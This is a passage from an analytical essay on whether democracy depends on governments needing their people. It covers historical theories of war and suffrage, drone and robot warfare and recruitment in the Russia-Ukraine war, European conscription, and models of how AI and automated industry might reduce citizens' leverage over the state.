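Ferejohn and Rosenbluth make the fullest case for taking the military explanation seriously. In their account, medieval lords who fought with small forces of heavy cavalry had no reason to share power with peasants. Guns later made large infantry armies worth having. But according to the law professor Rosa Brooks's summary of the argument in *Democracy Is Dependent on War*, kings could put off concessions to the poor for as long as plunder or deals with merchants paid for their troops. Mountain communities such as those of Switzerland were an exception. According to the Claremont Review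 of Books, they tended to govern themselves more or less democratically because each person's help was vital to their defence.

Ferejohn and Rosenbluth argue that the modern combination of votes for everyone and secure property came from wars that required both manpower and money. The poor supplied the manpower and the rich supplied the money, which gave both groups bargaining power. These wars had to be threatening enough to require full mobilization, but not so destructive that the state could not survive them. This condition resembles the intermediate threat in Ticchi and Vindigni's model. Ferejohn and Rosenbluth conclude that war no longer spreads democracy, and they ask what could replace mass armies in keeping democracy stable.

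Ferejohn and Rosenbluth's book covers 2,500 years, and its argument is stronger because the same pattern turns up in very different societies. But covering so long a period meant relying on other historians' work, as Ferejohn acknowledges in NYU Law's *A Fighting Chance for Democracy*, and it also makes it fairly easy to find wars that fit the argument. Brooks notes that coercion and propaganda were sometimes enough to prevent democracy even where the other conditions held, as in Russia and China.

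Perhaps armies never had much to do with democracy. India has never had conscription but has been a democracy for most of its history since independence, and Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has held free elections since. Most of the countries that became democracies between 1974 and 2000 were not fighting large wars. Portugal was an exception, but junior officers tired of fighting in Africa overthrew its dictatorship; it did not grant political rights in exchange for military service. Treisman's finding that rulers rarely moved towards democracy to motivate soldiers also supports this view. The wartime reforms in Britain and Canada are harder to reconcile with it, as is the evidence that conscript armies at war went with wider male suffrage.

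Military need may have helped create democracy without being necessary to sustain it. Once most adults can vote, a party that proposes to disenfranchise them is likely to lose the next election, and courts, unions and newspapers have their own reasons to resist. In the United States, for example, the Twenty-Sixth Amendment lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, after a campaign with the slogan "old enough to fight, old enough to vote". The draft ended two years later, and the voting age stayed at 18. But Britain had made the same change in 1969, years after it stopped conscripting anyone, so the draft can't have been essential even to that reform.

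Wartime taxes on the rich lasted less well, coming down within a few decades, which suggests that concessions survive when the people who won them also gain the power to defend them. Wealth may also have protected democracy, since very few democracies as rich as those of Western Europe have collapsed. This explanation accounts for countries that were already democratic, but not for the many others that became democratic while armies were shrinking.

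A third possibility is that governments' economic need for their people replaced their military need. Governments that no longer drafted people still needed nearly all of them to work and pay taxes, and workers could stop the economy more easily than conscripts could stop a war. This helps explain the newer democracies. In Poland, strikes forced the communist government to recognize the independent trade union Solidarity in 1980, and further strikes in 1988 helped push it into the talks that led to partly free elections. Black workers' unions put similar pressure on the apartheid government in South Africa. Oil states, which depend less on their people's work, have mostly remained authoritarian.

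The economic explanation has two difficulties. China's government depends on the work of hundreds of millions of people but doesn't let them choose it, so economic need is not enough to produce democracy. Union membership has roughly halved in rich countries since the 1980s, yet workers there have kept the vote. Defenders can reply that employers and governments still needed these workers even when they were badly organized, but that reply makes the explanation hard to test.

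Ferejohn seems close to this view. NYU Law reports that he accepts a government might need mass participation for reasons other than war, but worries that democracy may atrophy unless ordinary citizens are vital to some common effort. He asks whether technology will leave them with nothing to do except consume and vote.

The number of democracies stopped rising in about 2010 and, by some counts, has since fallen. This could be a delayed effect of the end of mass armies, but the pattern doesn't fit well, because democracy has weakened badly both in Turkey, which kept conscription, and in Hungary, which ended it in 2004.

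The decades since 1970 rule out the strongest form of the military explanation, that democracy fails soon after the state stops needing mass armies. But they can't show whether democracy can now sustain itself or still depends on people's work, because every large democracy still needs most of its people to work.

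## Drones and the demand for soldiers since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began the largest war in Europe since 1945. It has become the most automated large war in history, yet nearly five years later both governments are struggling to find enough soldiers.

President Volodymyr Zelensky put Ukraine's armed forces at 880,000 people in January 2025. That was roughly 2.5 to 3 percent of the population in the territory his government held, depending on how many people had stayed. Ukraine therefore has something close to a mass army, with a share not far below the twentieth-century average for great powers at war. Russia has sent a much smaller share of its people. Vladimir Putin said in September 2025 that more than 700,000 Russian troops were at the front, or about 0.5 percent of the population.

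Russia has had about 1.4 million dead and wounded, according to the Institute for Economics and Peace's site Vision of Humanity. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated Ukraine's casualties at 600,000 by December 2025, including 100,000 to 140,000 dead. Reader Supported News' *'Time Is Not on Russia's Side'* quotes this estimate and equates the total casualties to one in sixteen men aged 18 to 49.

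The two armies replace these men at about the same rate. Ukraine planned to call up some 30,000 people a month in early 2026, according to *Ukraine's mobilisation crisis* (2026), an analysis by the Polish state research centre OSW. The economist Janis Kluge estimates that Russia signed up about 30,200 in November. Ukraine mostly compels its recruits to serve, while Russia mostly pays them to enlist.

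Ukraine made nearly five million drones in 2025, and Putin said that Russia's forces received more than 1.5 million in 2024. Many are first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target using an onboard camera. Burke (2026), in *August in Ukraine*, quotes a Ukrainian defence source who said that drones inflict 97.8 percent of Russian battlefield casualties. The figure comes from one side, and drone casualties are easier to count than others because drones film their own hits. Still, there is little serious dispute that drones now cause most battlefield deaths.

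A weapon can cause most of the casualties in a war while armies still need large numbers of soldiers. Artillery caused most of the casualties on the Western Front in the First World War, when armies were larger than ever. To know whether machines are replacing people, we have to look at which jobs the machines have taken over.

### From Lyptsi to Operation Vivaldi

In December 2024 the 13th Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, without sending any soldiers onto the battlefield. *War by Other Means* (Severini, 2026) describes ground vehicles with machine-gun turrets advancing from cover to cover. Some of the drones overhead carried grenades and assault rifles, and others flew into their targets. Dozens of machines overran the positions, cleared mines and set up a defensive perimeter.

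The brigade's soldiers piloted all of these machines remotely, from outside the area under attack. They lost some flexibility and awareness of their surroundings but were safer, which was worthwhile for an army short of men. Lyptsi showed that a small attack could succeed with nobody exposed to fire, but it isn't clear that this one needed fewer people than an ordinary attack. A drone crew usually has a pilot and one or two others to navigate and prepare the weapons, and someone has to repair the vehicles and bring them forward.

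Ground robots have since become routine. Livingstone (2026) reported in *'We don't have infantry'* that machines increasingly held Ukraine's front line by February 2026. Their largest test so far is Operation Vivaldi, a counteroffensive in the Donbas that had retaken 176 square kilometres by the start of October. Lisunova (2026) reports in *Washington should pay attention to Ukraine's new robotic counteroffensive* that heavy drones carry ground robots 15 to 20 kilometres behind Russian lines and release them. The robots attack dugouts and supply routes, and have escorted surrendering soldiers back to Ukrainian positions. The unit that developed this tactic has carried out more than 100 such operations since January.

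Robots also handled 80 percent of the supplies and 90 percent of the evacuations of wounded soldiers during parts of the operation. These figures come from the commander of the robot unit, who has a strong interest in promoting it, but robots could plausibly do this kind of work. Driving food and ammunition to the front has become one of the most dangerous jobs in the army, and a robotic vehicle can do it without having to recognize an enemy or decide whether to shoot.

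Fighting is harder to hand over to robots. In the Vivaldi attack, robots broke into Russian defences and cleared the way for infantry, according to The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine's Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026). *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes a separate attack, reported in November, in which 28 armed robots advanced without soldiers and Russian drones defeated them. Axe expects the defeat to matter little, because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands and the next attack might get through.

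Most drones still need a pilot and a signal. Both armies jam radio links, so many drones now trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which limits their range and movement. Autonomy is another way to get around jamming. Ukraine's Saker Scout can recognize 64 types of military equipment and continue an attack after it loses contact, and Russia's V2U picks out targets without an operator. Severini writes that fully autonomous drones have already killed people in this war, but that full autonomy has only begun to affect strategy.

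The 3rd Corps, which led Vivaldi, is trying to replace 30 percent of its infantry with ground robots by 2027, according to Hill's personal blog, *Ukraine Update*. Even if it succeeds, replacing that share would probably not end a shortage like Ukraine's. Officials say the average brigade has only 40 to 60 percent of the people it should have. A brigade that needs 1,000 infantry and has 500 would still be 200 short if robots did the work of 300.

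### Is infantry becoming obsolete?

In 2013 the economics writer Noah Smith predicted that armed drones would make the human infantryman obsolete. He thought guns had ended the dominance of warrior nobles because they were cheap and almost anyone could learn to use one in a couple of weeks. In his view, once autonomous drones cost less than infantry for an army of any size, states would have no military reason to keep using people. He expected the price gap to keep widening, because machines get cheaper while rising wages and the increasing value societies place on each life make soldiers more expensive. He wrote in *The future of war is the future of society*, on his blog Noahpinion, that events had "utterly vindicated" him by 2025.

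Part of the forecast has proved correct. Drones have made it nearly impossible to gather troops for an attack. The Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, describes a "kill zone" stretching 15 to 25 kilometres from the front line, where any person or vehicle is at high risk. Soldiers advance in twos and threes instead of companies and battalions, according to an analysis by Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news outlet. In some sectors Ukraine may have only about 15 infantry soldiers per kilometre of front, compared with roughly 1,000 in the Second World War.

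Smith relies mainly on Michael Kofman, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment who visits the front regularly. But the Kofman report he quotes only partly supports his argument. Kofman found very few infantry in forward positions, and said that in many Ukrainian brigades the infantry no longer took most of the casualties, while drone crews and supply troops took more of them than before. He also thought artillery still mattered, especially when fog, wind or rain kept drones from flying. So the army still needed large numbers of people in dangerous jobs, but more of those jobs were now outside the infantry.

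Kofman's visits in 2026 give a similar picture. In April, *Update from the Battlefield* (Kofman and Evans, 2026) discussed a thinly held front and Russian infiltration tactics that had gained little. In August, *Frontline Insights from Ukraine* (Massicot and Kofman, 2026) described a still-growing role for drones and glide bombs, and exhaustion on both sides.

*The Strange Transformation of the Front Line in Ukraine* (Maurin, 2026), a French volunteer's account, helps to explain why an army still puts people in the kill zone. In January 2025, Maurin fought near Pokrovsk with a platoon that had to hold two positions a few hundred metres apart. One was a large open trench, already marked on maps. The first eight men sent there were out of action within a day, and the next four within ten minutes. The other was two holes dug under trees, with three riflemen in each and a drone bringing water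 and ammunition. The riflemen held it for ten days, pinning down the attackers while drones and artillery hit them.

In this example the drones did much of the killing, but six men made it possible by refusing to leave. An attacker who wants ground has to move to get past anyone still hidden there, and moving makes him visible to drones. Machines may eventually hold ground too. A robot with a machine gun can block a road, but it can't yet dig itself in, repair itself or check a cellar reliably.

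Officers and analysts whom Burke met in Ukraine in August said that drones still supported ground troops and armoured vehicles, which remained the core of the army. Some told him that a modern tank could survive ten to twenty drone strikes. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 2023 that new weapons had changed the war less than most people thought, and that deep, well-prepared defences were stopping attacks much as they had in the world wars. His argument deserves less weight now, because most of the growth in drones came later.

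In February, a commentator in *Where do Ukraine and Russia stand on the battlefield* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, said that manpower was no longer the critical factor, so time would favour Ukraine. But within weeks OSW called the lack of personnel the most serious obstacle to effective Ukrainian operations. The Ukrainian government has acted as if OSW were right. In June it set average pay for front-line infantry at about 300,000 hryvnia a month, ten times the minimum for soldiers in the rear. It would be unlikely to pay that much for a type of soldier it could replace.

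Smith could still be right about the longer run, since his forecast was about autonomous drones and most drones in Ukraine have human pilots. But the 28 robots Axe described faced the same problem as the tanks Fuller imagined in 1928, because the enemy had machines too.

### Ukraine's dispute over who serves and for how long

Ukraine badly needs soldiers, and its people can often avoid serving, so they meet the definition of a politically necessary population. They already had the vote before the invasion, but martial law has prevented national elections since then. They have bargained with the government over who has to serve, on what terms and for how much pay.

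In December 2023, Zelensky said that the military wanted to mobilize another 450,000 to 500,000 people, according to SCEEUS's *The Ukrainian Mobilization Challenge*. Parliament had already voted to lower the minimum draft age from 27 to 25, but he didn't sign the law until ten months after the vote. American officials later pressed him to lower the age to 18, and he refused.

OSW thinks Zelensky had both political and demographic motives. In the first round of the 2019 presidential election, 52 percent of his voters were under 40, and he may want to run again. Ukraine also has only about 1.5 million people aged 20 to 24, because so few were born in the early 2000s, and it will need them after the war. In 2025, young people protested against a law that weakened the anti-corruption agencies. The government withdrew the law and soon allowed men aged 18 to 22 to travel abroad. In the following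 three months, applications for protection in the EU from Ukrainian men aged 18 to 34 rose from about 16,300 to more than 77,000.

From February 2025, Ukraine's government offered people aged 18 to 24 a million hryvnia for a year's military service, but reportedly only several hundred signed up. This suggests that a state cannot always use money to avoid a political bargain with the people it needs as soldiers, since even a large payment is worth little to those who expect to be killed before they can spend it.

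Older men can be drafted, but many have refused. In January 2026 the new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that about two million were evading registration and some 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave. Attacks on recruiters rose from 5 in 2022 to 341 in 2025. In a March 2025 survey, 58 percent of respondents said they understood people who avoided service. Recruiters have become notorious for forcing men into minibuses, but the state can't do this to two million people without a much larger police force, and trying would cause much more public anger.

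People's willingness to serve also depends on who would command them. The 3rd Assault Brigade and the Azov Brigade have good reputations and have filled more than 90 percent of their posts, partly with volunteers. Elsewhere, new recruits often go to the hardest sectors or to units with poor commanders, and more than 80 percent of desertions happen during initial training. This fits Levi's account of taxpayers, whose cooperation also depends on trust.

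The most bitter dispute is about when soldiers can go home. Many of those who volunteered in February 2022 are still serving. Rob Lee, a military analyst and former US Marine, says in ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* that infantry in some brigades spend at least three months at the front without rotation, and often six or nine. Lawmakers dropped fixed terms of service from a mobilization law in 2024 because they thought the army could not spare the men.

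In June 2026 Ukraine's government finally offered soldiers fixed terms of service. Under the main contract in the Ministry of Defence's *Transformation of the Defence Forces of Ukraine*, a civilian joins the assault infantry for 14 months. Infantry earn an extra 10,000 hryvnia for each day holding a position and 40,000 for each day of an advance. Someone who spends ten of the 14 months on combat tasks can then stay out of the army for three years. Soldiers who have gone absent without leave may now return and choose among 55 of the most effective units.

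The people who had served longest got much less. The Kyiv Independent's *Long-awaited military reform falls short as troops express continued frustration* describes an officer who fought in the Donbas for more than a year and now works in the rear. To keep his job and have a definite end date, he would have to sign for two more years, and he would get about one year off in return for six years of service. Soldiers who don't sign a contract must serve until demobilization, in practice the end of the war.

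Fedorov promised to begin discharging these veterans in late autumn, but only if the situation at the front allowed it. The promise lacks credible commitment, since the government will have the least reason to keep it when it needs soldiers most. Iryna Friz, a member of the parliamentary defence committee, complained that the ministry had bypassed parliament by introducing the terms through experimental regulations. A law would bind the government more firmly than a regulation. The cabinet has since told the ministry to submit a bill on demobilization and terms of service by December 2026, according to Izvestia Ukraine's *У Міноборони готують законопроєкт про чіткі терміни військової служби* (2026). But Fedorov can no longer carry out the promise himself, because Zelensky had dismissed him by August.

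*Ukraine unveils reforms to address manpower shortage* (FDD's Long War Journal, 2026) questions how Ukraine can discharge veterans, soften the draft and fill its ranks at the same time. The government plans to do so partly by hiring foreigners. *Ukrainian Armed Forces pin hopes on foreign recruits* (Wilk, 2026) reports a goal of filling 30 to 50 percent of assault and infantry posts with them, compared with 5 to 10 percent in June. Unlike the Gulf rulers who hired foreign soldiers, the government would be hiring them partly to meet its own soldiers' demands.

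Ukraine is still debating how long soldiers must serve and who is exempt. In late November the military ombudsman, Olha Reshetylova, proposed a points system in which a year on combat orders could entitle a mobilized soldier to leave (Vivdych, 2026, *One year on combat orders could give Ukraine's mobilized soldiers grounds*). The General Staff, the ministry and parliament would have to agree. A week later the government was preparing to remove the protected status that lets tens of thousands of companies shield their staff from the draft (Zoria, 2026, *Thousands of Ukrainian workers to lose deferments*). That will put more men in the army but take them from the workforce that supplies it.

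### How Russia buys soldiers

Russia tried compulsion once, in September 2022, when Putin ordered the mobilization of 300,000 reservists. Several hundred thousand people left the country within weeks. Since then, the Kremlin has relied mainly on men who sign contracts for money.

Kluge (2026), in *Russian recruitment slows in November, but costs remain high*, estimates from regional budgets that 327,000 people signed contracts in the first eleven months of 2026. On 1 December the average regional signing bonus was 1.68 million roubles, more than a year's pay for the average Russian worker. Federal and local bonuses and recruiting agents' fees add to this, and Kluge expects the total to exceed a trillion roubles this year. At the present pace of recruitment, that is at least 2.8 million roubles per recruit, before wages or compensation for death and injury.

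The state can afford this, which costs roughly half a percent of annual output. Recruits have no say in how long the war lasts, and in practice their contracts have bound them to serve until it ends. Because each man signs up individually, often in a poor region where the bonus could buy a flat, the government never has to negotiate with recruits as a group. Relatives of the men mobilized in 2022 did organize protests to bring them home, but the authorities suppressed the protests.

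Russians who don't sign up have benefited too, because the Kremlin's payments to volunteers have allowed most families to avoid the war. Eckel, in *Russia Still Needs More Soldiers*, describes widespread fears that a new mobilization would follow the parliamentary elections of September 2026, but none had come by mid-October. Even a government that controls elections and jails its critics is wary of drafting people openly. This gives Russians some leverage, but they have gained only the chance to be left alone from it.

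This arrangement is getting more expensive. The average bonus rose by 31 percent in a year, yet 12 percent fewer people signed contracts. To pay for recruitment, regions have cut other spending, including payments to the families of dead soldiers (Kluge 2026, *Russian recruitment roundup, September 2026*). The federal government raised value-added tax from 20 to 22 percent in January 2026, largely to pay for defence. Western intelligence put Russian casualties 6,000 a month above recruitment, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Military Recruitment Plummets 10% in August Despite Record Payouts*. UNITED24 Media is a Ukrainian government project, and many wounded soldiers return to duty, so the army may be shrinking more slowly than this figure suggests.

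As money has become less effective at attracting recruits, the Kremlin has turned to coercion rather than political reform. Kluge notes that coercion has increased sharply in many regions, with reports of police detaining men and pressing them to sign military contracts. Ukraine's presidential office says Russia is also preparing to enforce call-up orders by barring people from leaving the country, taking out loans or selling property. This claim comes from an enemy government, but Russia has already introduced electronic call-up notices, which are much harder to dodge than paper ones.

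Russia resembles Iraq in the 1980s more than Britain in 1918. Oil and gas provide around a quarter of federal revenue, and the government spent that money on soldiers long before it considered giving up any power. In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, elites offer the vote when soldiers don't trust them to keep paying. A signing bonus requires little trust because the recruit or his family already has the money, whatever the government does later.

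### Conscription in the rest of Europe

The war has led other European governments to look for more soldiers too. Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, wants Europe to be able to deploy about 100,000 troops quickly to deter Russia. Experts quoted in Euronews' *Europe's hollowed-out armies* (2026) see problems in meeting that target. None of these governments seems to expect drones to remove the need to recruit.

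Germany has a little over 180,000 soldiers and aims for 260,000 by the mid-2030s. In December 2025 its parliament passed a law that requires young men to fill in a questionnaire about their fitness and willingness to serve, and phases in compulsory medical examinations. Service is still voluntary, and parliament would have to vote again to make it compulsory. On the day of the vote, pupils in dozens of cities skipped school in protest. Vision of Humanity reports that Germany is still struggling to find enough volunteers.

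Austria never ended conscription. In July 2026 its government announced a plan to lengthen military service from six months to nine and add refresher exercises for reservists. The change needs a two-thirds majority in parliament, so the coalition will have to win over either the Greens or the far-right Freedom Party (Murphy 2026, *Austria plans to extend military service in light of Ukraine war*).

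| Country | Kind of service | What recruits are offered |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Voluntary, from six months | About €2,600 a month before tax, and help with the cost of a driving licence |
| Austria | Compulsory, nine months under the new plan | €1,000 a month, almost double the present pay, and days of holiday |
| Croatia | Compulsory from 2026, two months | About €1,100 a month, and preference for public jobs |
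| France | Voluntary from 2026, ten months | At least €800 a month, with food and housing |

Nobody is offering these recruits a political voice, because they already have one. Austrians can vote at 16, before they are old enough to be called up. Danish women won the vote in national elections in 1915 and became liable for conscription only in 2025, the reverse of the order in the bellicist account.

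The vote has nonetheless affected the terms of military service. Germany's governing parties argued for months over compulsion before they settled on a questionnaire and good pay, and Austria's government can't add three months to military service without the opposition's help. In these countries, political rights that people won long ago make it harder for governments to use them as soldiers, which gives governments another reason to want machines.

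### Why partial automation can raise soldiers' leverage

Ukraine has sent millions of drones to the front, yet its infantry can command far better terms than in 2022. This is less odd than it looks. Suppose that the military result *V* depends on machines, *M*, and on people, *H*. While an army needs both, the relation is roughly:

$$V = M \times H$$

If *M* and *H* are both 1, a refusal to serve costs the army 1. If machines become ten times as effective, the same refusal costs it 10, because drones that destroy a defence are largely wasted when nobody can occupy the ground. Better machines therefore increase the leverage of the people who remain. Once machines can do everything people do, the relation changes:

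$$V = M + H$$

With machines at 10 and people at 1, the army now loses 1 out of 11, or about 9 percent, if soldiers refuse. Soldiers' leverage could therefore grow for years while robots improve, then collapse quite suddenly once robots can hold ground. Infantry pay in Ukraine is rising, as we would expect in the first stage, but we can infer almost nothing from this about how far away the second stage is.

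People could also lose leverage without full automation, if armies needed only a few operators. In one demonstration, one person controlled more than 200 autonomous drones. At that rate, about 70 people could launch Ukraine's average daily drone output in 2025. A real force would also need people to move, arm and repair the drones, and jamming would make them much harder to control. But a government could choose a few thousand such specialists for their loyalty and pay them well, which it could not do with 880,000 soldiers.

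Neither Russia nor Ukraine has come close to being able to do without its population. Throughout the war, both governments have needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers, and many more people to work in the factories that supply them, so the war does not show how either would treat a population it did not need.

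## Whether a great power could win with compute, capital and automated production

Ukraine's infantry gained leverage as drones improved, because the army could not do without them. But soldiers are only part of a war effort, and a great power fighting another would also need chips, electricity, factories and trucks. How much leverage people keep depends on how easily machines can replace them in all this work. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which appears in a standard formula:

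$$V = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}M^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

*V* is military power, *M* is machines and *L* is people, and the two have equal weight. A high σ means that machines replace people easily. The figures below are invented for illustration, for a state with 100 units of machines and 1 unit of people:

| | Easy to replace (σ = 2) | Hard to replace (σ = 0.5) |
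|---|---|---|
| Power if everyone cooperates | 30.25 | 1.98 |
| Power if half the people refuse | 28.66 | 1.00 |
| Power if everyone refuses | 25 | 0 |
| Loss if everyone refuses | 17% | 100% |

Both columns have the same number of machines and people. If everyone refuses, the country's power falls by 17 percent where replacement is easy and to zero where it is hard. In the hard case, increasing the machines from 100 units to 1,000 raises power only from 1.98 to 2.00, and it still falls to zero without people. When σ is 1 or less, no number of machines can make up for losing all the people. When σ is above 1, extra machines do reduce people's leverage, but only because replacement is already fairly easy. We therefore can't judge people's leverage from the number of drones a state has without knowing how easily machines can replace people.

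The elasticity of substitution between machines and workers may change over time. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines and workers need each other at any given level of automation, because machines can do only some tasks. As firms collect data and build more machines, the range of automated tasks widens until people hardly matter to output. Workers could therefore look indispensable in each year's statistics even as machines gradually took over their tasks.

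### What a long war needs, and who supplies it

The table below gives rough American employment in 2025 for each input to a long war. The figures cover whole industries or occupations, and most of the people counted do no war work.

| Input | Number of Americans | Whose cooperation it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Research, software and planning | About 1.9 million software developers and testers | Specialists |
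| Chips | About 200,000 in chip manufacturing | Specialists, many of them abroad |
| Energy | About 400,000 at electric utilities | Few to run it, many to build it |
| Mining | About 600,000, including oil and gas | A small workforce |
| Factories | 12 to 13 million | A broad public |
| Logistics and repair | About 12 million | A broad public |
| Fighting | 1.3 million on active duty | Volunteers, many with specialist training |
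| Holding territory | Part of the same force | A broad public, if the territory is large |

Automation has advanced furthest in research, software and planning. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, and that AI has begun to produce original proofs on long-standing mathematical problems. In military planning, James Lacey of the Marine Corps War College reports in his Small Wars Journal essay *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) that an AI system called Smart Maven made American targeting five times faster, and that adding the language model Claude made it ten times faster again. American forces used the system to plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days.

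The people who still set the goals, check the results and give the orders are mostly specialists, and some have considerable leverage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note that at most American AI companies a double-digit percentage of researchers are Chinese nationals, and warn that removing them would drive talent abroad. But a government can keep such people with money and visas without conceding anything to the rest of the population.

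Chip factories are already highly automated, with overhead robots carrying wafers between machines, but they still need experienced engineers to keep the machines working. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, employs more than 80,000 people, and it had to bring many workers from Taiwan to start up its new factory in Arizona. Hendrycks and colleagues call the West's reliance on Taiwan a critical weakness, because a Chinese invasion could cut off its supply of new AI chips. The American government therefore depends more on foreign engineers than on its own public for chips.

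A power station needs few people once it is running, but building one and connecting it to the grid takes electricians, welders, crane drivers and line workers. People still do nearly all of this work, although a few robots now install solar panels. The United States has roughly 800,000 electricians, and training one takes several years, so a government could not quickly replace those who refused to work.

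Mining needs far fewer people than it once did. In Western Australia, hundreds of driverless trucks carry iron ore, and staff in Perth supervise some of the mines from about 1,500 kilometres away. Even a complete strike by American miners would involve well under 1 percent of the workforce. Foreign governments may be a bigger threat to supply than striking miners. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, which go into the magnets in drone motors. When it restricted exports in 2025, Ford had to close a Chicago car plant for a week.

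Factories depend on a much larger share of the public. Industrial robots weld and paint very well when every part arrives in the same position, but people still do most of the wiring and final assembly. By Binder's account, the newest robots can fold laundry and put together cardboard boxes, which is impressive progress, but they are still far from being able to build a missile.

Wartime production is especially hard to automate because the product keeps changing. Ruitenberg (2025) reports in *Europe ponders how to ready industry for war, without being at war* that Ukraine develops new drones in cycles of about eight to ten weeks, and that a European Commission official thought any drones Europe stockpiled now would be obsolete by the time of an attack. A robot line that takes a year to set up is of little use for making a drone that is outdated in three months, whereas workers can learn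 a new design in days. AI that could reprogram robots as quickly would remove much of the workers' advantage.

Logistics uses more machines than factories do but still employs millions of people. Amazon, for example, has more than a million warehouse robots and about 1.5 million employees. A few companies run driverless trucks on Texas highways. Repair is harder to automate than factory work or logistics, because each breakdown is different and the mechanic often has to reach into an awkward space to find the fault. In a long war much of the equipment is damaged at any one time, so an air force could be grounded within weeks if its mechanics refused to work.

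Ukraine's experience shows that drones are far from replacing soldiers. In trials, one person has controlled more than 100 drones, but for now NATO is planning for more operators. *Europe's Rearmament May Be Missing the Lessons of Ukraine* (Oren, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NATO set a target of training five times as many by the end of 2027.

Holding territory will probably need the most people for the longest time. Lacey expects AI to run the opening battles of a future war entirely, with no human able to follow them, but he thinks the United States will need ground troops afterwards. The losing side may refuse to give up, both sides may run out of drones and missiles, and the AI may fail in unfamiliar situations. Military planners have long used a rule of thumb of about 20 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants to control a hostile population. For Taiwan, with 23 million people, that would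 mean some 460,000 soldiers, or nearly half of China's army. The rule is based on past insurgencies, and cameras, drones and AI surveillance could greatly lower the number.

A state can win some wars without occupying territory. The United States could succeed in a war over Taiwan by sinking China's invasion fleet. Great powers are also unlikely to occupy each other while they have nuclear weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with a massive AI-driven advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker could never fully test a plan to destroy all the rival's weapons at once, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or deliver them in other ways. If Fearon is right, wars between great powers will depend mostly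 on ships, aircraft, missiles and production, and will need fewer soldiers than conquest does.

### The case for winning without the public

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that wealth and population used to underpin a state's influence, but that AI changes this by "effectively turning capital into labor". A state that can run a million capable AI agents in effect gains a million skilled workers who never tire or strike. Its economic power would then depend on the quality of its AI and the number of chips available to run it.

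They also think AI could produce weapons that give one state a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure, or sensors that locate its nuclear submarines. Fearon's argument is a good reason to doubt that any state would risk relying on such sensors. A crippling cyberattack seems more plausible, and it would need hardly any soldiers.

Companies are already spending as if compute will matter enormously. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft put about 400 billion dollars into capital projects in 2025, much of it for AI data centres. That is more than 1 percent of American GDP, although some of the spending was abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of GDP. The project employed well over 100,000 people at its height, while a large data centre may need only a few hundred once it is built.

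Chips and software can't make artillery shells, so the argument also depends on automated industry. Binder has made the most careful estimate of how fast such an industry could grow. He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, such as how much electricity, ore and machinery making aluminium takes. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s, and American military planners later used it to study how quickly industry could mobilize for war.

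Binder took the US government's tables for 402 industries in 2017 and replaced the workers with robots and chips. He then calculated how fast this economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. He found that physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for the time it takes to build things. Today's economy takes decades to double, partly because extra factories need extra workers, whereas the factories in Binder's model make the robots and chips that do the work. His estimate assumes no new inventions, and making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes it. An economy that put half of its output towards people's needs would still double every 20 months.

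Small differences in timing would then have very large military effects. After *t* years, an economy that doubles every *d* years has grown by a factor of:

$$2^{\,t/d}$$

If automated industry doubles every year, a two-year head start makes a state's industry four times as large as it would otherwise be. A state with a tenth of its rival's industry would catch up in about three years and four months if the rival didn't automate. Binder concludes that a country with few people but an autonomous industrial base could field far more firepower than a much more populous country without one.

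Robots would not have to outnumber people to do more work than them. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) points out that a billion humanoid robots, a high forecast for 2050, would still be only about a tenth of the human population, although factories can make robots without help from existing ones. Their economic importance depends on how much each one does. A robot that worked 7,000 hours a year at human speed would do the work of about four people, so a billion of them could do more work than the world's labour force of some 3.6 billion.

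The cost of robots is also unlikely to protect workers for long. Binder gives the example of a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker costing $30 an hour. If the robot works around the clock, it pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, though it can do only a small part of what a factory worker does.

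All of this depends on AI that can do any cognitive work a person can do, and on robots it can control well enough to do the physical work. Binder thinks the robots would follow fairly easily from the AI, since people have operated machines by remote control for decades, in surgery and deep under the sea. That shows machine arms can do skilled work when a good enough mind controls them, but it is much weaker evidence that they can do it cheaply, for years, in mud and dust. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current AI was not close to the level this requires and that he had failed to automate his own job.

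He also considers what would happen if there were a few tasks that robots could never learn. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he argues, workers freed from the other tasks could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. The economics is convincing, but the effect on workers' leverage depends on how much output the state wants. A state that wanted to grow twentyfold would still need its whole workforce, now in jobs no machine could do. A state content with its present output could manage with one worker in twenty and ignore the rest. A state with a dangerous rival would probably want the growth.

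### Spreading AI through a skilled economy

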